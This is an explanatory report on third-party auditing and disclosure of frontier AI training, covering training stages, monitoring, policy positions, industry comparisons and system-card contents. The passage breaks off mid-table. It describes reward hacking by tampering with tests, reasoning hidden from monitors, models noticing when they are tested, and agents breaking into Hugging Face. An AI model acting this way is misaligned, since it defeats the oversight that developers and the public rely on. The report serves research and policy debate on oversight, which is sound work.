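# Third-party audit and disclosure of how frontier AI models are trained

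## What training practices are and who can see them

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Training turns a very large body of text and other data into a working model. Training practices are the choices the company makes in that process, such as which data to use, which behaviour to reward and what to do when a training run goes wrong. Outsiders can try out the finished model, but they seldom see how the company made it, and most of what they know about its training comes from the company. Under proposals for third-party audit, independent experts would examine the company's records and publish their conclusions. People disagree about how much those experts should see and who should choose and pay them.

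### From raw data to a released model

A developer first collects text, code and images from the web and from licensed collections, and adds material written by its own earlier models. Only the developer has the full list of sources and knows what it filtered out. The material from earlier models matters for safety because it can pass their faults on to the new model. OpenAI addressed this in guidelines published in September 2026. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, under the guidelines a developer should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model (one whose behaviour departs from what its makers intended), such as producing data or scoring other models, so that it can undo the effects.

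The next step is pre-training, the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. The private facts about this stage include the model's design, the amount of computation used and how well the model predicts. Researchers measure prediction by perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to new text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that lower perplexity, along with some design changes, makes models better at reasoning without writing the steps down, which leaves less for a human or a program to check.

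Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, partly through fine-tuning on examples of good answers and partly through reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model towards attempts that score well. The grader may be a simple program, such as one that runs software tests, or another AI model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains the best-known failure, reward hacking, in which the model finds a risky or unintended way to get a high score. If a model earns points by tampering with the software tests, it will learn to tamper. Someone who has access only to the finished model can observe this habit but not the scoring rule that produced it.

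Throughout training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given moment. Comparing two of them can show when a behaviour first appeared. The developer also keeps logs of faults and alarms. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's alarm system, in which classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text it produces) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false positive. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

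Someone also has to decide whether a training run continues. IT之家 reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist should each hold a veto. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in RL on its latest models intended for deployment, and said that its largest planned run remained on hold. This followed a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The public learned of the pause because OpenAI announced it, but a decision to continue despite a warning normally leaves no public trace.

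Developers usually deploy a model inside the company before releasing it, which can reveal problems that formal tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks produced failures that existing tests had not captured, and that the company paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's current sequence of research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Everyone involved in these reviews belongs to the organisation. Most outsiders first encounter a model at release, usually with a system card,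 the developer's document on its training, tests and safeguards. Developers do not release every model; OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Why it matters who reads the chain of thought

Many current models write out a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or action. Developers use it to understand what the model is doing. If a model writes that it is about to cheat, a monitor (usually another AI model that reads the text) can catch it. Researchers call the ability to detect misbehavior this way monitorability.

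Training can make a model's chain of thought less reliable as evidence of what the model is doing. Suppose the model writes a chain of thought *c* and then an answer *y*. A grader that sees only the answer gives a score *r*(*y*). A grader that also reads the reasoning gives *r*(*c*, *y*), so the wording of *c* can itself raise or lower the score. If a model cheats on a programming task and admits it in its reasoning, and the grader deducts points for the admission, the model could raise its score either by not cheating or by cheating without admitting it. The second option works whenever the grader can't detect the cheating from the answer alone. Rewarding reasoning that looks careful carries the same risk, because it trains the model to write such reasoning regardless of what it does next.

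Hiding *c* from the grader removes this direct pressure, but not others. The same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training one can change the other. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cites work by Hadida and colleagues in which supervising only the outputs led to obfuscated reasoning, which carried over to tasks the model had not seen. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, found that obfuscation can arise even with no optimisation pressure against the chain of thought. They also proved that monitoring can work only if the reasoning carries some information about the output (that is, their mutual information is above zero). This is not sufficient, because a real monitor may fail to extract the information or may judge it badly.

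*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes two further ways a chain of thought can become harder to monitor. The reward may not capture what the developer wants, or the model may use latent reasoning, which takes place in its internal activity and never becomes text. OpenAI's November study adds that RL and model-generated data can both increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. The company calls its measures imperfect proxies, but expects models' chains of thought to become harder to monitor as the models grow more intelligent.

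### A claim worth checking

The claim that "automated graders did not see the model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning" is a good test of what each kind of outside scrutiny can achieve. It is either true or false of a given training run, and the company holds the direct evidence, which is the grader's code and the record of what text reached the grader.

The practice behind the claim, as The Indian Express summarizes it, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. It is one of the guidelines OpenAI published in September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured and evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls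 the guidelines initial, and the practice is a norm for future conduct. The company makes a factual claim, which could be false, once it says or lets its readers assume that it trained a particular model in line with that norm.

There is good reason not to assume this separation holds, because it has failed at two companies. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI disclosed that graders had read chains of thought in some of the RL for its recent models. It found this out only after building a system to detect such cases and running it over past training. Redwood Research saw OpenAI's account in draft, and its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete attempts at a task) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate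 processes* describes a technical error at Anthropic that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. A smaller error of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6 near the end of its training. If either company had declared before these discoveries that its graders never saw the reasoning, the declaration would have been false, though made in good faith.

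OpenAI concluded that its own error had probably done little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the company's monitorability measure stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the news had caused. The remaining doubt is about small effects at large scale. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marked it down only there, that would be 15 trajectories in a million (the review's figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake), far too few to move an average. But RL runs are so large that this might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. Judging whether it would requires knowing how much RL OpenAI did, which the company withholds as commercially sensitive. OpenAI staff told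 the reviewers that they thought the scenario unlikely but could not share why. Redwood thought that a reader who suspected OpenAI of selective reporting would find the published case "absolutely not convincing".

### Who can see what

Some observers see much more of a training run than others. The table ranks them from least to most, based on what each ordinarily sees.

| Observer | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
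|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | System cards, company posts, press reports | Whatever the developer leaves out |
| Researcher with ordinary model access | Answers, summaries of reasoning and tool use of released models | The full chain of thought, the weights, all training records |
| Contracted tester | A model or product, sometimes before release, and some information on its design | Most records of the training run |
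| Regulator | Documents that the law obliges the developer to produce | The run itself, as it happens |
| Embedded evaluator | Checkpoints, code, training data, monitoring systems and staff, as the agreed task requires | Matters outside the agreed task |
| Employee | Code, logs and internal discussion around their own work | Restricted work of other teams |

The researcher in the second row has black-box access, which means sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that users of its models normally see final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions, but not the chain of thought itself, which the company hides to keep rivals from training on it. In an internal test, attempts to extract the hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2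 Astra.

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer and has access to its internal systems. This can include white-box access, which lets the evaluator inspect a model's weights and internal activity. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four such organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they receive checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, and can talk to the engineers responsible, depending on what each evaluation needs. Employees' access is not limited in this way. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but objected that they give less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

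Regulators are the hardest to place in the table. A regulator with the power to demand records could in principle see more than any embedded evaluator, but regulators usually work from documents that can contain little about the period before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses Californian and European Union law, applies its risk process to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal deployment only in some cases. Employees come last in the table because they see the most, though even the people running the training did not notice the grading errors for a time.

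### Evaluation, verification and audit

These observers also do different kinds of work. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, or assesses a practice against a standard. The developer doesn't need to have made a claim first. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two new security flaws that could have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent was using.

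Verification means checking whether a specific statement by the developer is true. Apollo Research, one of the four embedded organisations, will do this with several statements about OpenAI's models. The first, as thezvi quotes it, is "Training did not incentivize subversion", and Apollo will have checkpoints, training data and records of interventions to test it against. Checking the claim about graders requires the same type of work.

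*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as an audit in which a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence the findings deserve. They argue that publication cannot replace auditing, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, and because outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, is about to attempt something close to an audit at OpenAI, with one assessment of alignment and another of monitoring. ITPro says they will focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Brundage and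 colleagues want audits to cover more than a single run, including information security, internal deployment and how a company makes safety decisions.

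## Four views on who should check the developers

Few people in this debate defend complete secrecy or want developers to publish every training record. They disagree about who should decide what outsiders see. Some would leave that decision to the developers (developer discretion). Others want a law that makes developers publish more (mandatory publication) or open their records to independent auditors (mandatory audit). A fourth group wants government inspectors who can stop a training run (state control).

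People combine these positions and move between them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, backed disclosure laws in 2025, and by November 2026 he was asking for audits, resident evaluators and a power to block training. OpenAI warned in 2025 that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies down, and a year later it asked Congress for mandatory national rules. The premises of each position matter more here than who holds it, because an argument can still be good after its author has abandoned it.

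### Developer discretion

The first argument for leaving the choice to developers is that the assessment methods are new. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the Forum's members, which are large AI developers, use outside assessors. According to the Forum, few organisations can assess a frontier model rigorously and securely, and nobody has set technical standards for tests of dangerous capabilities. Two assessors may design their studies so differently that their results can't be compared. A law that required assessments now would send every developer to the same few organisations, which have no agreed method.

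The right amount of outside checking also varies from model to model. An assessor may check the developer's own tests, by rerunning them or judging whether they measure what they should. It may also apply its own methods, including attempts to break the model's safeguards, or provide expertise the developer lacks, for instance in a classified field. The Forum suggests that a targeted check of the developer's results may be enough for a model far below any danger threshold, while a model near a threshold might need independent tests as well. It says developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". A uniform legal rule could waste scarce assessors on models that hardly need them.

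Outside assessors also work at a disadvantage. To repeat a developer's test properly, they may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rubrics. The Forum says this is often difficult. Some of the techniques are company secrets, and a frontier model can give different outputs to the same input, so a failed replication may prove little. The Forum concludes that outside assessment can complement a developer's internal safety work but cannot replace it.

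Another concern is that rules may be written too early. Amodei states it clearly in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, although he no longer thinks it decisive. In 2023 and 2024, he recalls, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, or might itself misbehave on a dangerous scale, but not what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers. He connects this with an argument associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. The dilemma only partly supports waiting, because a regulator who waits for better information may lose the chance to act.

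The argument that has carried the most weight in Washington is that regulation could slow AI development. In 2025, when it announced a letter to California's governor, OpenAI asked readers to imagine trying to win the Space Race with California's aerospace and technology industries caught in state-by-state regulation. It wanted companies to follow federal and global safety guidelines, and cited its own agreement to let the federal government evaluate its models. President Trump went further on the day he and several chief executives signed a voluntary accord, promising that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He said the executives understood that they had to police themselves, and that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation. Read charitably, he meant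 that developers who choose what to disclose must still obey the criminal law.

New rules may also burden companies they were never meant to cover. Some provisions of California's and New York's frontier AI laws apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether this spares them the cost of compliance.

Competition might even reward openness. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes what he calls the "Race to the Top". He says that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If this works as well as he says, responsible practices can spread without legislation. But he doesn't think it works well enough, and thezvi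 quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

The case for discretion has two main weaknesses. First, a developer that chooses when and how deeply outsiders may look can avoid finding problems. The Forum itself reports that replication often reveals subtle but important ones, such as errors in how the developer ran a test or results that change with small differences in wording. Second, much of the case is an argument for waiting, which weakens as methods improve. The Forum's report describes current practice and does not oppose legislation, and two of the Forum's founding members, OpenAI and Anthropic, now want audits written into law.

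The argument from speed also depends on how people think a technological lead should be used. Trump said that the United States could not stifle AI and was "leading by a lot". But InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that he has also cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules. Amodei, by contrast, wants to preserve the lead through stricter export controls so that American companies have room to develop their models more carefully.

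### Mandatory publication

Supporters of mandatory publication argue that many readers will find problems that a single auditor would miss. An auditor is one team with one set of methods and limited time. A public document can reach competitors, academics, journalists, former employees and patient amateurs, any of whom may notice what the others missed. A developer also can't persuade all of these readers to soften their conclusions, as it might with an auditor it hired.

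Two well-known research efforts reflect this view. A group centred on Stanford University produces the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. Researchers at Mozilla and the think tank Open Future have worked on what should go into the public summary of a model's training data that European law now requires. Training data shows why one reader may not be enough. A novelist wants to know whether the developer copied her books, a privacy lawyer looks for personal records, and a safety researcher looks for text written by earlier, misbehaving models. It would be hard to find one auditor who could represent all three.

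Publication is useful, but the law should still compel it because the first company to publish puts itself at a disadvantage. By describing its training methods, it gives its rivals something they can use and receives nothing in exchange. Each company may therefore prefer that all of them publish and still keep its own methods secret, and the temptation to do so grows as the methods become more valuable. A law that binds every large developer removes most of that disadvantage, though it doesn't help against rivals abroad that the law cannot reach.

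Amodei also argues that publication helps lawmakers learn what to regulate. In 2025 Anthropic wanted developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical safety incidents. Scientists and the public could then watch risks emerge, and legislators could later write stricter rules for the risks that proved real. On this account, publication answers Hayek's objection by giving regulators the information they lack.

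thezvi, an independent reader of published risk reports, says that those from Anthropic and OpenAI, and sometimes Google, often contain material that is embarrassing for the companies or very alarming. But he doubts that a law could stop a company from gaming the reports, and thinks xAI or Meta could write one that satisfied the rules but revealed little. He also accuses Anthropic of having written one safety framework for California's law and keeping another "for real". He thinks readers can notice when a company ignores the spirit of a disclosure rule, but may not be able to do anything more about it.

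Brundage and colleagues also object that public information seldom gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. However many people read a document, they can't check what it leaves out. Defenders of publication could reply that a good law would require the missing details, and that penalties for false statements would make companies careful. That would help with facts a company can safely publish, but not with security measures that an attacker could study or training methods that a rival could copy.

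Mandatory publication can support audits by giving auditors claims to verify. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who has led work on the transparency index, is one of the many co-authors of Brundage and colleagues' proposal for audits, though the proposal states that authorship does not mean agreement with all of it.

### Mandatory audit

A developer cannot safely publish some of the evidence, so supporters of audit want an outsider to read it in private and report what it shows. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers, product-testing laboratories and penetration testers, who are security specialists hired to attack a company's systems. All of them work under controlled terms.

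The same could be done with training records. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors interview staff and see training processes, the inside of the model, how computing power is allocated and records of decisions. The depth of access would depend on how much confidence the audit is meant to give. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement, and an AI system might summarise material too sensitive even for that. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would get the full version. For the claim about graders, a specialist would read the grading code and the logs and give the public a verdict.

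Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both for-profit and non-profit, to do most of the checking, so that it doesn't depend entirely on governments having enough skill, staff and agility. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee them, using government-approved standards, and could withdraw their accreditation. The proposal relies largely on incentives to make audits more common, such as audit requirements in government purchasing and clearer insurance rules. The call for a general legal duty comes from the developers themselves.

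In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) supports outside audit for a different reason. He wants developers to slow down so that safety work can catch up, but a promise to slow down does little if rivals can't tell whether the company is keeping it. His first step is therefore to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They would verify that a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help to judge the training process as well as the finished model. He says they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Besides informing the public, these audits would let competitors believe one another's promises. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other developers, and Amodei called on governments to require it of every frontier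 developer.

In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed the principle too. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, says that OpenAI would prefer independent technical assessments to be a federal requirement. Federal policymakers could then set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to highly sensitive information. He also argues on democratic grounds that public standards and independent verification should replace the "fragmented system of private governance" in which frontier developers largely write their own rules for managing the gravest risks. In the same statement, OpenAI supported some state bills that it had earlier declined to endorse, a change Lehane attributes to the recent jump in capabilities.

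Critics suspect OpenAI of self-interest. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* observes that rich developers already do everything on OpenAI's list. If the list became law, a large company could comply easily, while a smaller one would have to build a department to do so. Lehane answers that the rules should bind only the handful of well-funded laboratories at the frontier. Whether that would spare smaller companies depends on how Congress defines the group, and the startups' complaints about revenue thresholds suggest that it may be hard to define.

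A more practical objection is that audits depend on earlier steps. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) sets out a federal framework that would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the government's main institution for frontier safety. In a comment on the framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, finds that its duties form a sequence, although they look like a list, and that its most important parts, including third-party audits, depend on prerequisites it does not state. Both sceptics and supporters of regulation have noticed that someone has to write a standard before anyone can audit a training run against it.

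Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which run from AAL-1, the best of current practice, to AAL-4. They suggest AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and acknowledge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. But only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. If the law required audits tomorrow, they would therefore catch honest mistakes more reliably than lies. That could still be quite useful, since both known cases of graders reading chains of thought were, by the available accounts, honest mistakes. Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would have more work if audits became compulsory. They therefore have an interest in the outcome, as OpenAI does, though this doesn't make their argument wrong.

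### State control

Supporters of state control care most about what happens after someone finds a problem. An auditor can report that a training run is dangerous, but a company that disagrees can carry on training. A public report afterwards is of limited use when the possible harm is large and irreversible, and may come during training or internal deployment. Only a government, they argue, can compel a company to open its records and order it to stop.

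PauseAI, a campaign group, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until people know how to build them safely. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban "superintelligent" AI. When Amodei published his proposals for legislation on 30 November 2026, Casar replied that slowing down was insufficient and that the country must ban "AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. PauseAI and Casar could hold this view even if auditors were competent. If nobody yet knows how to control such a system, an audit can establish that the developer followed its procedures, but the procedures may be inadequate.

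Others doubt that private checking does what it promises. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits can turn into "rituals of verification", which reassure people without giving them much of the information they wanted. If an audit makes an AI company slightly safer but the public much less worried, the company faces less pressure and may take risks it would otherwise have avoided. Brundage and colleagues share some of this concern, and warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". thezvi notes that the major laboratories already test their models before release and use third parties, but this doesn't mean that the tests constrain what the laboratories do.

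WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, an Associated Press report on a local news site, includes similar doubts from universities. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, is sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing and points to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society says that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the harm. Unlike inspection, liability is imposed by a court after the damage, but the prospect of paying for it is supposed to make companies careful beforehand. Amodei wants to keep existing liability but thinks it isn't enough alone, and thezvi agrees.

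Amodei has moved some way towards state control. In his earlier essay, he wanted the government to be able to block or deter the deployment of a model that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. By November, InfoCom reports, he wanted this power to cover training too, and the government could use it when a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests, and a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait of its own.

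Amodei still rejects a general pause. He thinks it is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes careful companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would discover that he was wrong. thezvi also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would, his disagreement with PauseAI is about China, and a treaty with China that both sides could verify might settle it. If he would not, they disagree about the danger itself, which is a much deeper disagreement than who should inspect the laboratories.

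One argument against state control is that governments may lack the expertise or abuse the power. Amodei would limit the power to block a model to the four risks he names and add protections against political favouritism. State inspection may also leave outsiders knowing no more than before. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Washington was keeping the rules of its federal model review private, which annoyed smaller AI companies. The framework reportedly includes a 30-day review, during which the government would hold submitted models in high-security environments, log access in detail and limit access by the company's own employees. It appears to exclude open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download, including Chinese models that worry Washington. Such a review seems inconsistent with Trump's praise of self-policing.

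### What other industries can and cannot teach

All sides draw comparisons with industries that outsiders already inspect. Brundage and colleagues complain that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. The complaint is fair, but whether outside inspection would work for AI depends on what made it work elsewhere.

Financial audit is the model for confidentiality. An accountant reads a company's private books and publishes an opinion, which investors rely on without seeing the books. That arrangement carries over well to AI audits. But accountants apply detailed standards that took decades to write, and they can check many entries against records the company does not control. If a firm claims to have ten million dollars in the bank, the auditor asks the bank. Most records of a training run are on systems the developer controls,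 so an AI auditor has fewer independent records to check against. Accounts also describe a period that has ended, while Brundage and colleagues say that a finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks.

People who think private audit gives false comfort can point to Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by keeping private auditors and creating a public board to supervise them, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which people who think audit can be repaired cite as evidence. Brundage and colleagues' "auditor of auditors" follows the same pattern.

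Amodei cites banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, since regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. In both cases, an outsider who is continuously present can see how a firm behaves on an ordinary day. But a bank supervisor is a public official who can demand records without the bank's consent, while an embedded evaluator at an AI company currently works under an agreement with that company. The banking precedent therefore supports a stronger arrangement than the one developers have adopted. Even with those powers, federal supervisors did not prevent the 2008 failure of Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in American history.

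Aviation appeals to people who want a regulator that can block releases. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that frontier models, like aircraft under the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), undergo technical testing and auditing, and that the government be able to block or reverse the release of any that fail. The power to ground an aircraft after approval suits AI particularly well, because a model can reveal new dangers in use. But certification at release would come too late for some dangers. An airliner endangers passengers only once it flies, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any release certificate would have applied. Engineers also understand metal fatigue far better than anyone understands why a model misbehaves. And the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work, an arrangement investigators criticised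 after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A government AI inspector would be similarly tempted to rely on the developer's engineers, because they know the model best.

Under drug approval rules, a manufacturer must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and it files its plan for a human trial before the trial begins. An AI developer could similarly state before a reinforcement learning run what information its graders would receive, so that an auditor could later compare the plan with the logs. Drug regulators also inspect factories, since a sample of good pills doesn't prove that the firm made every batch properly. These inspections may be the closest precedent for auditing training practices, because they treat the production process itself as evidence.

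A review process like the one for drugs would struggle to keep pace with frontier AI. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory pipeline, and he wants to shorten that time for medicines that AI helps discover. A frontier model may have several successors within one year. Test results may also be less reliable for models than for drugs. Researchers can test a drug on some patients and estimate its effects on others because human bodies are broadly alike, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

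Amodei thinks the comparison with aircraft may stop applying, because the most powerful systems might come to resemble nuclear materials that could be made into weapons. Such systems, he writes, would need more aggressive regulation. The nuclear comparison favours state control, because merely possessing nuclear material is dangerous. But a stolen model would be harder to detect than stolen uranium, which inspectors can find missing by weighing what remains, because a thief can copy the model's weights and leave the original in place.

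None of these industries relies on the firm's discretion alone, which counts against leaving everything to developers. But they differ in who does the checking. Accountants are private, bank supervisors are public, and aviation uses both private and public checkers.

### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk is worth taking for faster medical progress, but much of it is about questions that evidence could answer.

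| Factual question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Do published documents tell readers enough to catch a false claim about training? | Mandatory publication may be enough for many claims | Someone needs access to private records |
| Can researchers work out how a developer trained a model by studying the finished model? | Secrecy about training matters less | Outsiders depend on the developer's records |
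| Can an auditor with inside access confirm or refute a specific claim with today's methods? | The case for mandatory audit now is strong | Developers can argue for waiting, and supporters of state control can argue against relying on audits |
| Do developers voluntarily give evaluators the access they need? | Developer discretion looks workable | The law has to compel access |
| Do auditors become lenient when the developer chooses and pays them? | Private audit needs other funding, or public inspectors must replace it | Private auditors can do most of the work |
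| Do employees reliably expose problems that formal checks miss? | Protecting them may achieve much at low cost | Outsiders need regular access of their own |
| Would deep access leak secrets that help rivals or attackers? | Developers have a good reason to restrict it | Confidentiality is a weak excuse for refusing auditors |
| Do developers change course when outsiders report a danger? | Publication and audit can work without a power to stop training | The state needs that power |
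| Can governments recruit people able to judge a training run? | Direct state inspection is practical | The state must license private experts or rely on the developers' own |
| Would mandatory checks slow American developers enough for Chinese rivals to overtake them? | The argument from speed has force | The lead leaves room for caution |

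## What published documents say about training

Supporters of mandatory publication and supporters of mandatory audit disagree about how much readers can learn from documents alone. The documents developers already publish give both sides some evidence. They are long, and parts of them embarrass the developers, but most contain very little about how the developer trained its model.

### From model cards to risk reports

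Researchers designed the first of these documents for much smaller models. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that anyone who releases a model should attach a short document with nine sections covering, among other things, the model's intended uses, its accuracy for different groups of people, and the data behind it. They made an exception for training data because a developer might be unable to provide the details. Timnit Gebru, a co-author, also led a companion proposal, *Datasheets for Datasets*, in which whoever assembles a dataset answers standard questions about why they made it, what it contains and how they collected it.

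The largest developers once published many details of how they trained their models. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave the model's size (175 billion parameters) and the names, sizes and sampling weights of five sources of text. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset make-up and training method, citing competition and safety. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, say developers became more secretive about data because they wanted an advantage over their rivals and less exposure to liability.

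Today's system cards mainly describe what a trained model does. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one entry for data and training, followed by many on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes periodic reports on the risks of its models and practices, and these and its system cards refer to each other. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and referred readers to its August risk report for the reasons.

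### What three cards contain

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is tens of thousands of words long. Its section on data and training has three paragraphs, one of which covers older models' test scores. In the other two, just over a hundred words in total, OpenAI says it trained Astra on "diverse datasets", filtered the data, and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before it answers. The same section of the card for *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, from earlier in 2026, at least named the kinds of source: the public internet, partner companies, and users and human trainers.

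The Astra card contains more information about training elsewhere. OpenAI says that it trained the model against an automated attacker, built protections for users under 18 into post-training, and penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across many tasks. It also reports that the model reasoned slightly more often about how it would be graded or monitored as training went on. These facts are useful, but they are scattered, and readers cannot tell which others OpenAI could have included.

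Companies can also change these documents after release. OpenAI has revised the Astra card several times and keeps a public log of the revisions. In September it corrected some health scores after finding a misconfigured test, and removed a plot "to reduce confusion". Saving a copy would let readers hold a company to its original wording.

Anthropic's description of training hardly changes from one system card to the next. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the company's November card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls this part "The Usual Model Training Summary". It usually names the types of data sources and the general post-training methods. The table compares Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenAI's for Astra and Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is about a year older.

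| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Partly disclosed: filtering, but no sources in the training section | Partly disclosed: kinds of source | Partly disclosed: kinds of source and media |
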